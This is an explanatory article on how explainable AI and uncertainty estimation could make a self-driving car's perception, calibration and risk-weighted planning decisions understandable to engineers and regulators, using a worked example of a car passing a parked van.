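# Can Explainable AI Make a Self-Driving Car's Perception and Risk Decisions Understandable to Engineers and Regulators?

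## What does a self-driving car work out before it acts, and what would count as explaining it?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a person driving. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive in any likely situation. At level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to watch the road.

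Much of a self-driving car's software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit recorded data. An engineer can learn almost nothing from reading those parameters one by one. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give people understandable accounts of what these networks do. In driving, much of what needs explaining is probability, because sensor data never establishes for certain whether a shape is a pedestrian or which way that pedestrian will walk. The software makes estimates and considers risk, the probability of each harmful outcome combined with its severity, when it chooses a path.

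### One scene, stage by stage

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a van parked at the kerb on a residential street. Its cameras pick up a small patch of something past the van's far corner. It may be a pedestrian about to step out or a rubbish bin.

Perception turns sensor data into objects with classes, positions and speeds. The data comes from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector easily identifies the van as a stationary vehicle, with a score near the top of the scale. For the patch, it divides its score between "pedestrian" and other possibilities. These scores may not be calibrated, meaning that they may not match how often the detector is right. Designs differ, but many detectors pass on only a list of the candidates that score above a cut-off. They drop a patch that scores too low, along with its probability. If the patch does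 make the list, the list may label it just "pedestrian", with no sign of the detector's uncertainty.

The detector cannot score a person who is completely hidden behind the van. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this gap with two roads where perception finds a similar stretch of free space. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other runs past a school that has just let out, with a school bus waiting, so children may cross between the parked vehicles and the legal speed may be too fast. The date also matters, because children are less likely to be there on a school holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better than current systems at this kind of inference.

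The prediction stage estimates where each detected object may go. A pedestrian's goal can't be observed directly, so current learned predictors commonly output several possible futures. The figure by the van might wait, step out and stop, or run across. A planner that receives all of these paths with their probabilities can prepare for the unlikely run, which it couldn't do with only the most likely path.

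The planner chooses the trajectory, which is the path and speed over the next few seconds. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) splits the job into mission planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to pass the van or wait) and motion planning (the exact path the wheels can follow). Near the van, the planner compares candidates such as holding speed, slowing while moving out, and stopping, then outputs one. This step loses the most information, because a trajectory that slows beside a van doesn't record the alternatives or the probabilities behind them. The control software needs only the trajectory, which it converts into steering and braking.

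Many designs add a backup. Ullrich and colleagues state that an AI component in a highly automated car must either never make errors or have a monitoring component that detects them and steps in. A rule-based backup checks the planned trajectory against fixed conditions, such as enough room to stop, and outputs a pass or fail, with a fallback manoeuvre if the plan fails. Most of the research monitors for planning that Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed are decision trees, chains of simple tests that give each proposed manoeuvre either a safe-or-unsafe label, which discards the degree of danger, or a single risk score. These trees use the description of the scene, not the images. If perception has already dropped the patch behind the van, the tree cannot test for a pedestrian there and can pass a plan that a fuller description would have ruled out.

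### Pipelines and single networks

Engineers call this chain of parts a modular pipeline. According to Ullrich and colleagues, it remains the dominant design for automated driving, with neural networks doing more and more of the work inside the modules. Because each module has a fixed interface, a team can test it against its own specification and replace it without proving the whole car safe again. After a fault, the interfaces also let an engineer check whether the patch was on the object list, and then whether the prediction module forecast a path into the road.

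An end-to-end model is one trained network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory, with or without readable intermediate outputs. Training adjusts the whole network together to drive well, and faint evidence about the patch can in principle influence the trajectory without first being turned into a label. However, there may be no object list to inspect. Some of these models therefore produce a readable map of the scene along with the trajectory, but the map may not have influenced the trajectory. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a planner by Sadat and colleagues in which a readable output does affect the decision, because the planner uses a forecast of which parts of the road other people and vehicles will occupy to calculate the costs that rank the trajectories. Kuznietsov and colleagues still warn that intermediate outputs in general give insight into a network without directly explaining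 what it decided.

The two designs are less distinct than their names suggest. Modules are often neural networks themselves, so dividing the system into stages can leave an engineer with several smaller black boxes. Researchers also now let prediction and planning inform each other instead of running them strictly in sequence, because a pedestrian's next step depends partly on what the car does. Ullrich and colleagues report that predictions which take the car's own plan as given lead to more aggressive driving, while predictions that ignore it make the car more reactive. Letting the two modules inform each other may improve the driving, but it weakens the case for checking each module alone, since a fault can arise from the interaction between two modules that both meet their specifications.

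### Four things to explain

Whether the car slowed beside the van or held its speed and hit someone, a person who asks why could want any of four answers.

1. The contents of the scene estimate: did the system register a pedestrian, a bin or nothing?
2. The certainty: what probability went with the pedestrian, and with each path the pedestrian might take?
3. The weighing: how heavily did a possible collision count against delay, harsh braking or a swerve towards oncoming traffic?
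4. The origin of the values: why did the network, given those pixels, compute that score and not a higher one?

Knowing one of these answers does not give us the others. A log entry reading "pedestrian, low probability" records what the car detected and how certain it was, but not why it held its speed. The planner may have given little weight to unlikely collisions, or every alternative may have scored worse. Braking is just as ambiguous, since a likely pedestrian and a modest weight on harm can produce the same deceleration as an unlikely pedestrian and a heavy weight. A heat map showing that the detector relied on the edge of the van helps explain the detector's score, but not what the planner did with it.

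The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes a hypothetical crash in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists what an investigator should be able to find in the vehicle's records: how the system represented Molly, how confident its detection and tracking were, what probabilities it gave her possible next moves (such as speeding up), which plans it considered, and what risk value each plan carried. The paper also asks for the uncertainty threshold at which the system selected a plan or a measure to reduce the risk. These records would largely show what the system represented, how certain it was and how it weighed its options. To explain where the values came from, the paper asks for the detection and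 tracking method and a justification of it, but knowing which algorithm processed the image would not explain why that trained network gave Molly a low score.

### Faithful, plausible, post hoc, interpretable

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. "The car slowed because a pedestrian might step out" is plausible beside a parked van, but it would be false if the network had responded to a shadow on the asphalt. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a convincing but wrong explanation can lead people to rely on the system too much or too little.

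Much of the early research did little to guard against this. Omeiza and colleagues point out that people wrote the explanations in many driving datasets by rationalising what a vehicle had done, and that researchers then trained explanation models on those sentences. Such a model learns how an onlooker with no access to the planner would account for the manoeuvre.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. For example, *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) explains driving behaviour by attributing intentions to it, such as letting a pedestrian cross. In a system that is interpretable by design, the decision passes through quantities a person can read. Its explanations are more likely to be faithful, because those quantities are part of the computation. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues note that a system built wholly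 from readable parts can still be too large for an auditor to trace.

They also separate explaining a decision from justifying it. A company can show that slowing beside the van was good driving without knowing how the network produced that decision. This may satisfy a passenger, but it gives no assurance that the car will drive well beside the next van.

### The engineer and the regulator

An engineer has to locate a fault before fixing it, because the fix depends on where the fault lies. If the detector scored the patch too low, the team may need more training images of half-hidden people. If prediction left out the path into the road, new images for the detector will not help. If both were right and the planner undervalued the danger, the team needs to change how the planner weighs danger. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous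 Driving*, expect engineers to need far more informative explanations than lay users do, so that they can debug the system. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, also distinguish explanations for the public from technical ones, which cover algorithms and sensor data and let experts adjust the underlying model.

A regulator has to judge whether a whole fleet is acceptably safe. Even a perfect account of one stop beside one van would not help much in estimating how often the same software will miss a child over millions of journeys. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish outcome-based explanation, which covers what a vehicle saw, decided and did, from process-based explanation, which covers how a company designed, tested and governs the system. Their examples of process questions, which only evidence from many cases can answer, include whether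 pedestrian detection works equally well for people of colour and whether the design gives people with reduced mobility more time to cross.

The roles of engineer and regulator overlap. Omeiza and colleagues group accident investigators with regulators, and an investigator needs nearly as much detail about a single event as an engineer does.

### What researchers have built

Kuznietsov and colleagues give the fullest overview of the field. They searched three publication databases in September 2023, kept 84 publications, and sorted the work into five uses.

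Interpretable design replaces or restructures the model itself. One planning method searches over a small set of named manoeuvres, simulates the results of passing the van or waiting, and keeps the search tree for people to inspect. Such designs may support formal claims about safety. However, they depend on experts to choose the right manoeuvres and assumptions, so they can contain human modelling errors. Understanding these designs also takes considerable expertise. The review found no end-to-end model in this category.

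A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that imitates an opaque one. In one of the reviewed papers, Ponn and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict a camera detector's score from facts about the surroundings, then calculated how much each fact contributed. This method could show engineers which conditions go with weak detections. It offers no formal guarantee, because the surrogate may differ from the original in the very cases where the original fails.

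Interpretable monitoring uses a readable model to check an opaque one. In one example, a second network, built to recognise concepts with human names, tests whether an object detector's output is plausible. Designers can add such monitors to existing systems, but a monitor uses computing power, and one that is too simple will miss unsafe plans. Readable components could also take over when a monitor detects a problem.

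Auxiliary explanations are by-products of the model's operation, mostly heat maps and attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Auxiliary explanations are easy to produce and are the most common kind in research on end-to-end models. Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that they usually reveal too little to improve safety or trustworthiness, and that they can look right when they are wrong.

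Interpretable validation happens before a car reaches the road. Researchers use methods that people can understand to generate difficult behaviour by other road users, such as a pedestrian crossing at a bad moment. They then describe the resulting failures in logical statements about what happened and when. Only five of the reviewed works fall into this category.

There is little evidence that any of this helps a human reader. Three papers in the interpretable-design category include a user study, and the reviewers consider one of those studies thorough. No papers in the monitoring and auxiliary categories include one.

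### The shortage of work on planning

The reviews agree that early research favoured perception. Atakishiyev and colleagues attribute this "significant focus on perception-based explanations" to the insight such explanations give into how accurately a car senses its surroundings. Three of the twenty entries in Omeiza and colleagues' table of explanation methods concern planning, and two of those mainly explain robots' plans. The third, by Nahata and colleagues, explains a model of collision risk and lets a user ask what would have had to be different for the model to produce another output.

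Research coverage had changed somewhat by late 2023, when Kuznietsov and colleagues found that control was the most neglected task. Their tables list a fair number of works under "planning and prediction", but of the fourteen in the interpretable-design category, eight are about forecasting goals, trajectories or lane changes, and only six are about choosing the vehicle's own motion. A forecast of whether a pedestrian will step out is an input to the car's risk assessment, so explaining the forecast doesn't explain how the car weighs the risk.

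This is partly because researchers lacked data. In 2021 Omeiza and colleagues found that nearly all public driving datasets lacked the intermediate states of the vehicle's software, and most offered only video of the road. Researchers could use these recordings to study how a network responds to an image of a parked van, but not to see which plans a real car considered and rejected as it drove past. The survey listed only driving simulators and one dataset of recorded trajectories as starting points for studying those plans.

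## How sure is the car of what it sees, and do its probabilities mean what they say?

If the detector reports the patch behind the parked van, it does so as a short row of numbers. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that give each object a score for every class and a three-dimensional box with a centre, size, heading and velocity. The paper's versions also output a variance for each position and size coordinate. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a pedestrian's position might be given as "12 metres ahead, give or take half a metre". This extra output is still unusual. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes state-of-the-art detectors as producing boxes and class scores with no estimate of uncertainty.

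The class scores look like probabilities only because a formula puts them between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. Softmax, the best-known conversion, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores add up to 1. Raw scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for bin become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every raw score raises the pedestrian score to 0.87 but doesn't change the ranking, so the detector is right exactly as often as before. Training tends to inflate raw scores because larger numbers lower the penalty on examples that the network already classifies correctly. Many detectors instead use a sigmoid, which converts each class separately and has the same weakness.

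Softmax also divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes, whatever the camera sees, so it can still assign a probability of 0.9 to "pedestrian" for an object unlike anything in the training data.

### Noise in the scene and gaps in the training

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) modelled two kinds of uncertainty in networks that label pixels and estimate depth. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the scene. More training images would not reveal the part of the body that the van covers, for example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the patch is the front of a mobility scooter and the training set contained hardly any, more examples would help. Engineers need to distinguish the two because the first calls for a better view, from another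 sensor or a slower approach, and the second for more data.

A detector can estimate the aleatoric part of its uncertainty by predicting its own variance. During training, the penalty for each coordinate is error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ², where σ is the predicted standard deviation. For an error of one metre, the penalty is 1.31 if σ is half a metre, 0.50 if σ is one metre, and 0.82 if σ is two metres. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error, so the network learns which kinds of image go with large errors. This method needs only one run of the network per image. However, the predicted variance is also learned, so it can be wrong on objects that were missing from the training data.

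The two classic methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty measure how much several predictions for the same image disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through one network several times and switches off random parts of the network each time, which ordinary dropout does only during training. An ensemble uses several copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies usually agree on familiar objects and may disagree on strange ones.

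By 2020 there were many such detectors, but Feng, Harakeh and colleagues found them hard to compare because researchers had used different networks, datasets and measures. Their paper, *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), reports a controlled comparison on one image detector and three driving datasets.

The classic methods have done poorly in recent tests. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried both on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They compared the stated coverage of the position intervals with the observed coverage at every level from 0% to 100%, then averaged the gap. It was about 4 percentage points for a camera detector that predicted its own variance, 29 for an ensemble of six and 36 for Monte Carlo dropout. Part of the problem is that a program has to match up the boxes from different runs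 before it can measure their disagreement, and on a crowded street it tends to merge neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object.

Computing time and memory are a further problem. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses occupancy maps, which divide the space around the car into cubes, here half a metre wide, and label each one as empty or as part of some kind of object. One run of the base network took 0.42 seconds and 7.1 gigabytes of memory, while an ensemble of five took 2.11 seconds and 35.5 gigabytes. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 29 metres in 2.11 seconds.

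Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need only one run. Heidrich and colleagues record the network's internal description of each cube across the training data, then measure how densely those descriptions cluster around a new one. Low density indicates that the input is unfamiliar. The measurement adds 0.03 seconds. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained parameters as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values. This method gives every box an estimate of epistemic uncertainty without changing what the detector does.

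None of these methods cleanly separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that separating them is often impossible, and they treat softmax scores as informative about scene noise only where the density is high.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Engineers test calibration by counting. They run the detector on labelled recordings, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the fraction of detections that were correct. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

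ECE = Σ (share of all detections in the bin) × |average score in the bin − fraction correct in the bin|

Suppose a detector outputs 100,000 boxes for possible pedestrians, and 1,000 of them fall in a bin with scores near 0.02. If the scores were calibrated, about 20 of those boxes would contain a pedestrian, but according to the labels, 100 do. Pedestrians are five times as common in this bin as the scores imply, and the gap between the fraction correct (0.10) and the score (0.02) is 0.08. The calibration error averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the boxes. This bin holds only 1% of them, so it adds 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. If every other bin were perfect, the detector would have an excellent calibration error of 0.08% despite giving near-zero scores to 100 boxes that contain pedestrians.

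Such a fault may not show up in published figures at all. Beemelmanns and colleagues average their results over score cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, which is reasonable for comparing methods but excludes every box in the example. They do, however, keep common classes from swamping rare ones by computing the error for each class and then averaging the classes equally.

The measured error also depends on what counts as a correct detection. The researchers follow the nuScenes rule, which counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within two metres of the real object's centre. At a kerb, two metres can separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in the car's path. When the researchers gave partial credit according to distance, the camera detector's error was 27%, compared with 8.6% under the nuScenes rule.

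Engineers can correct much of the simple error after training. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one constant, which undoes the inflation in the softmax example. Isotonic regression is more flexible and learns a rising curve that maps scores to observed frequencies. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such corrections for each class separately on clean recordings, then tested them on other clean recordings and on versions with ten kinds of simulated damage, such as snow, fog and excess brightness. They also tried adding a measure of density so that the correction could change when the input looked unfamiliar.

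| Detector and correction | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, none | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, isotonic | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera, isotonic with density | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar, none | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, isotonic | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar, isotonic with density | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The correction still helps in bad conditions, but the remaining error is more than twice as large for the camera and almost four times as large for lidar. Adding the density measure makes little difference here. It helped more when the team trained and corrected the camera detector on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore. The error there fell from 10.1% without correction to 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with density added. For the distance-weighted measure, even the best correction left the camera's error above 22% on clean recordings. The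 corrected scores are a rough guide to how often an object is somewhere near the box, but a much weaker guide to how near it is.

In occupancy mapping, the average calibration error can change little even when a model gets much worse. Under simulated corruption, the base network of Heidrich and colleagues lost about a third of its accuracy, measured as the overlap between predicted and true shapes averaged across classes, which fell from 0.21 to 0.14. Its uncorrected calibration error rose only from 5.8% to 6.5%. The likely reason is that most of the 640,000 cubes in each map are empty air, which the network labels correctly in any weather. *OCCUQ* focuses on epistemic uncertainty, while *VoxSAOR* (2026) models the aleatoric uncertainty caused by blocked views and ambiguous depth, and also claims better calibration.

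Trajectory predictors have the same problem with softmax. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that scores a fixed set of possible paths. It replaces the model's last layer with one whose epistemic uncertainty grows as a scene departs from the training scenes, and adds a separate noise term for things such as a road user's unclear intentions. The paper reports better calibration than earlier models on nuScenes, including in tests across locations. The probabilities still cover only the paths in the set, so they add up to 1 even if the real path is far from all of them.

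### From a score to a region with a guarantee

Conformal prediction does not try to make the scores honest. It uses past errors to draw a region large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, and it works with any model. Take the position of a pedestrian and a target of 90%:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, measure how far the predicted position was from the true one. This distance is the case's score, and a larger score means a worse prediction.
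3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With n = 99 that is exactly the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
5. For every new pedestrian, draw a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around the predicted position.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors from smallest to largest. If the new case resembles the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time, and then the circle contains the pedestrian. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works or on whether its errors follow a bell curve. The one condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics, so 99 frames of the same pedestrian would not count as 99 cases.

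A fixed radius is too wide for a pedestrian in plain view and may be too narrow for one behind a van. Ries and colleagues therefore divide each error by the detector's predicted standard deviation before sorting, then multiply the result by the predicted deviation for each new object. This raised the overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones from 75% to 80% in tests on KITTI, a German driving dataset. They apply the same idea to classes, producing a list such as "pedestrian or cyclist" that contains the true class at the chosen rate and is easier for an engineer to read than a column of scores. With the better of two methods and a 99% target, the lists on KITTI averaged fewer than two entries.

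A guarantee for each coordinate of a box gives a weaker guarantee for the whole box. A flat box in an image has four coordinates, and the chance that at least one falls outside its interval can be as high as the sum of the four separate chances. When Ries and colleagues set each coordinate at 90%, the guarantee for the whole box was therefore only 60%. The boxes contained the true object between 69% and 75% of the time, which is above the guaranteed 60% but well below 90%. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would need 97.5% for each coordinate.

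Conformal prediction can also correct the older uncertainty estimators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it brought the coverage of the prediction regions from both an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout close to the 95% target.

### Why 90% on average may not cover the child by the van

The guarantee holds only on average across cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs. A method that covers none of those 100 but 9,000 of the other 9,900 still has 90% coverage. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, as Ries and colleagues also did, but they need enough labelled examples of each. For 90% coverage they need at least nine, because with eight the rule would use the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. For 99% they need at least 99. They cannot calibrate separately for a group that the labels do not distinguish,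 such as children partly hidden behind vans at dusk.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, coverage varies around 90% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about three points, so an unlucky team might get 85% without knowing it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives stricter rules that achieve at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. The rule that needs the fewest cases requires 29 to give a finite answer, and another requires 170.

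A change in conditions is harder to fix because it breaks exchangeability. Such changes are routine. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road-test data week to week and finds shifts caused by new routes with more U-turns, large vehicles cutting in more often, and temporary road changes that slowed the test car. The car can also cause a shift itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a controller that uses the uncertainty regions moves the car differently, so nearby people and vehicles respond differently and the old calibration data no longer describe their behavior.

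Some shifts in traffic conditions do not reduce coverage. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions built from low-speed traffic with a 90% coverage target covered 99.8% of cases in high-speed traffic, because fast vehicles mostly go straight. The paper presents this as evidence that coverage survives a shift in speed, but it tested only the easier shift, from slow to fast traffic. Regions built from fast, straight traffic would probably be too small for slow vehicles that turn and stop.

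Researchers can widen the regions to allow for a shift. In one result from *A Unified Perspective*, the engineer adds the largest change in error they expect, so if errors could grow by up to 0.3 metres, the 0.6-metre circle becomes 0.9 metres. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also assumes a limit on how far the new conditions can differ from the old ones. The guarantee applies only if the shift stays within that limit, which someone has to choose before seeing the new conditions.

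*JEPA-Shield* (2026) notes that its guarantee holds for a typical trajectory, but not for all the candidates a planner examines at once. A planner that uses the regions to pick the safest-looking candidate can therefore favour one whose forecast happens to be too optimistic.

### People who never become a box

Every measure so far applies only to objects that the detector found. The calibration error averages over detections, and a conformal region is built around a detected box. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states this limit for its own method, which covers only the objects and moments that its designers included. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, that pedestrian has no score or variance and does not worsen the calibration figures.

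Engineers can account for missed objects by calibrating the confidence cut-off with a method called conformal risk control. The method tries each possible cut-off on n labelled images and records the average fraction of real objects missed. It then keeps the highest cut-off for which (n × average + 1) / (n + 1) stays within a chosen limit. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the average on those images must be no more than about 19.2%.

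*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applied this to real images of bad weather and night driving. A cut-off set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed between 28% and 36% at night. Separate cut-offs for each night condition brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a planner to treat as real obstacles. In fog, a single cut-off for all weather missed about 25%. This is an early preprint, and its detector was trained on everyday photographs, so one built for driving should do better. Still, in poor light some real objects score as low as empty background, so no cut-off can separate the two.

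Some objects produce no candidate box at any cut-off, which can make a strict budget impossible to meet. Even this method can identify misses only in labelled recordings. Taylor and colleagues remark that a miss on the road leaves no trace. The labels are also incomplete, because a person labelling camera images cannot mark a child completely hidden by the van.

### Explaining the doubt

When the detector reports high uncertainty, an engineer will want to know what in the image caused it. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán et al., 2020) introduces Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that searches for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model more certain. It uses a second network that can compress an image into a short code and rebuild an image from any such code. Starting from the code of the uncertain image, CLUE searches nearby codes for one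 whose rebuilt image makes the model less uncertain but still resembles the original. The difference between the two images is the explanation. For the patch behind the van, the changed image might show a shoulder and an arm, which would suggest that the model was uncertain because the outline of a body was missing. In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing these explanations.

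There may be many ways to remove the same doubt. For example, the patch would also become clear if it looked unmistakably like a bin. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore produces a varied set of changes, while the original method gives only one. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), adds a summary across many inputs for people who audit a model. It also notes that there had been little work on explaining uncertainty.

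Uncertainty attribution divides a prediction's uncertainty among the parts of the input and maps the result, so an engineer can see which regions contributed most. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes one such method, by Wang and colleagues, which adapts the attribution maps that researchers use to explain predictions. A related method, in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), splits the epistemic uncertainty of each detection among several mechanisms, but its test videos show pedestrians and dancers, not driving scenes.

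No published study appears to have tested CLUE or gradient-based uncertainty attribution on driving data. CLUE would be especially hard to apply there because its second network would have to produce realistic street scenes, including the rare objects that cause the most doubt. The nearest evidence from driving is indirect. Ries and colleagues cite earlier work in which predicted variance was correlated with an object's distance, how much of it was out of sight, and image quality. These correlations are useful across thousands of boxes, but they do not identify the cause of uncertainty in any single box.

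Heidrich and colleagues tested how often a corrupted scene gets a higher uncertainty than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. Softmax scores reached 55%, an ensemble of five models 70%, and their density measure 80%. They then corrupted only the front camera and checked whether uncertainty was higher in the affected part of the map. The density measure fell to 58% and the ensemble to 55%. These two estimates can often reveal that something is wrong with a scene, but they are little better than chance at showing where.

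Suppose the log from the van scene contains a pedestrian score of 0.3 and a position accurate to half a metre. If the team has checked its detector on similar streets in similar light, the engineer can assume that about three in ten such boxes hold a pedestrian, and can judge whether the planner responded sensibly at those odds. A low density next to the score would suggest collecting more examples, while a large variance with normal density would suggest a poor view. The engineer would have to go back to the images and experiment to find out whether the van's edge, the rain or an unusual coat kept the score at 0.3. If the log has no entry for the patch, the engineer has none of these numbers to work with.

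## How does a planner turn uncertainty into a decision about risk?

A planner has to turn the detector's numbers into one action. Beside the van, it might compare holding speed with slowing while moving out. For each candidate trajectory, it needs the possible outcomes, such as a safe pass or a collision, with a probability and a cost for each. The cost is a single number that can combine injury, delay and discomfort. Three rules for comparing trajectories recur in the research.

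The simplest is to choose the trajectory with the lowest expected cost, which is the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

expected cost = Σ (probability of the outcome) × (cost of the outcome)

A planner that minimizes expected loss treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 100 the same as a certain loss of 0.1, so a little saved time can outweigh a small chance of serious injury.

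A chance constraint puts a ceiling on the probability of a collision, and the planner chooses the cheapest trajectory that stays under it:

minimise expected cost, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

The designer sets δ, for example at 1%. The ceiling takes no account of how bad the collision would be.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst cases. The designer picks a share α, such as the worst 5%. The planner ranks the outcomes from worst to best, works down the list until their probabilities add up to 5%, and averages the costs of that part alone. The cost at which this tail begins is the value at risk. Optimisation software often uses an equivalent formula, which *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, adopts for its safety limit:

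CVaR = min over t of [ t + (expected value of max(cost − t, 0)) / α ]

The t that gives the minimum is the value at risk. With α at 100%, CVaR equals the expected cost. As α shrinks, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst outcome.

### The parked van in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The detector gives a probability q that the patch behind the van is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian there steps out with probability 0.2. If that happens while the car is holding its speed, the collision carries a penalty of 100. If the car has slowed, it hits the pedestrian at a much lower speed, and the penalty is 15. Slowing always adds a penalty of 0.5 for delay and a 0.01 chance of a rear-end crash with a penalty of 20.

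The expected cost of holding is q × 0.2 × 100, or 20q. The expected cost of slowing is q × 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 + 0.01 × 20, or 3q + 0.7. The two are equal when q is about 0.041.

| Measure | Hold, q = 0.10 | Slow, q = 0.10 | Hold, q = 0.02 | Slow, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Probability of any collision | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 40.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 5.7 |

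A planner that minimises expected cost slows at q = 0.10 and holds its speed at q = 0.02. A planner that minimises CVaR, here the average cost over the worst 5% of cases, slows at both values. The CVaR figures for q = 0.02 assume that the two kinds of accident cannot happen together. If the car holds its speed, the worst 5% consists of a 0.4% chance of a cost of 100 and a 4.6% chance of no cost, which average 8.0. If it slows, the worst 5% consists of a 1% chance of a cost of 20.5, a 0.4% chance of 15.5 and a 3.6% chance of the delay cost alone, which average 5.7. With these numbers, the planner would hold its speed if the designer averaged over more than the worst 28% of cases.

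With a ceiling of 1% at q = 0.02, the chance constraint allows the planner to hold its speed but not to slow down, because it counts a bump from behind the same as hitting a pedestrian at full speed. At q = 0.10 both options exceed the ceiling, so the planner has to find a third, such as stopping well before the van. A designer could avoid the first problem by setting separate ceilings for different kinds of collision, but would still have to rank the harms.

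Changing the harm values can also flip the decision. If the harm value for hitting the pedestrian at full speed were 200 instead of 100, holding speed would have an expected cost of 0.80 at q = 0.02, and slowing would again have the lower expected cost. Correcting the detector's scores could flip the decision too. If a pedestrian were actually present in 10% of the cases the detector scored at 0.02, as in the badly calibrated bin described earlier, the planner would hold its speed even though slowing had half the expected cost.

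The decision therefore depends on the probability, the harm values and the rule for combining them. The explanation "The car held its speed because the object was probably a bin" gives only a rough idea of the probability and omits the harm values and the rule.

### Tail risk in recent planners

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 use CVaR, often applying it to distances instead of injuries. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) generates several possible futures for the traffic around the car. It measures how far the car would fall short of a required distance in each future, then penalises the average of the largest shortfalls. This is stricter than a 5% chance constraint, which a plan meets by keeping the distance in 95% of futures, because CVaR also penalises the size of the remaining violations. But that size is measured in metres, so driving half a metre too close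 to a child counts the same as driving that close to a bin, unless the designer requires different distances for them.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) also uses distances. For each candidate trajectory, it calculates the clearance in each predicted future and averages the smallest clearances. It then calibrates this average against what other road users actually did, which guards against an overconfident predictor.

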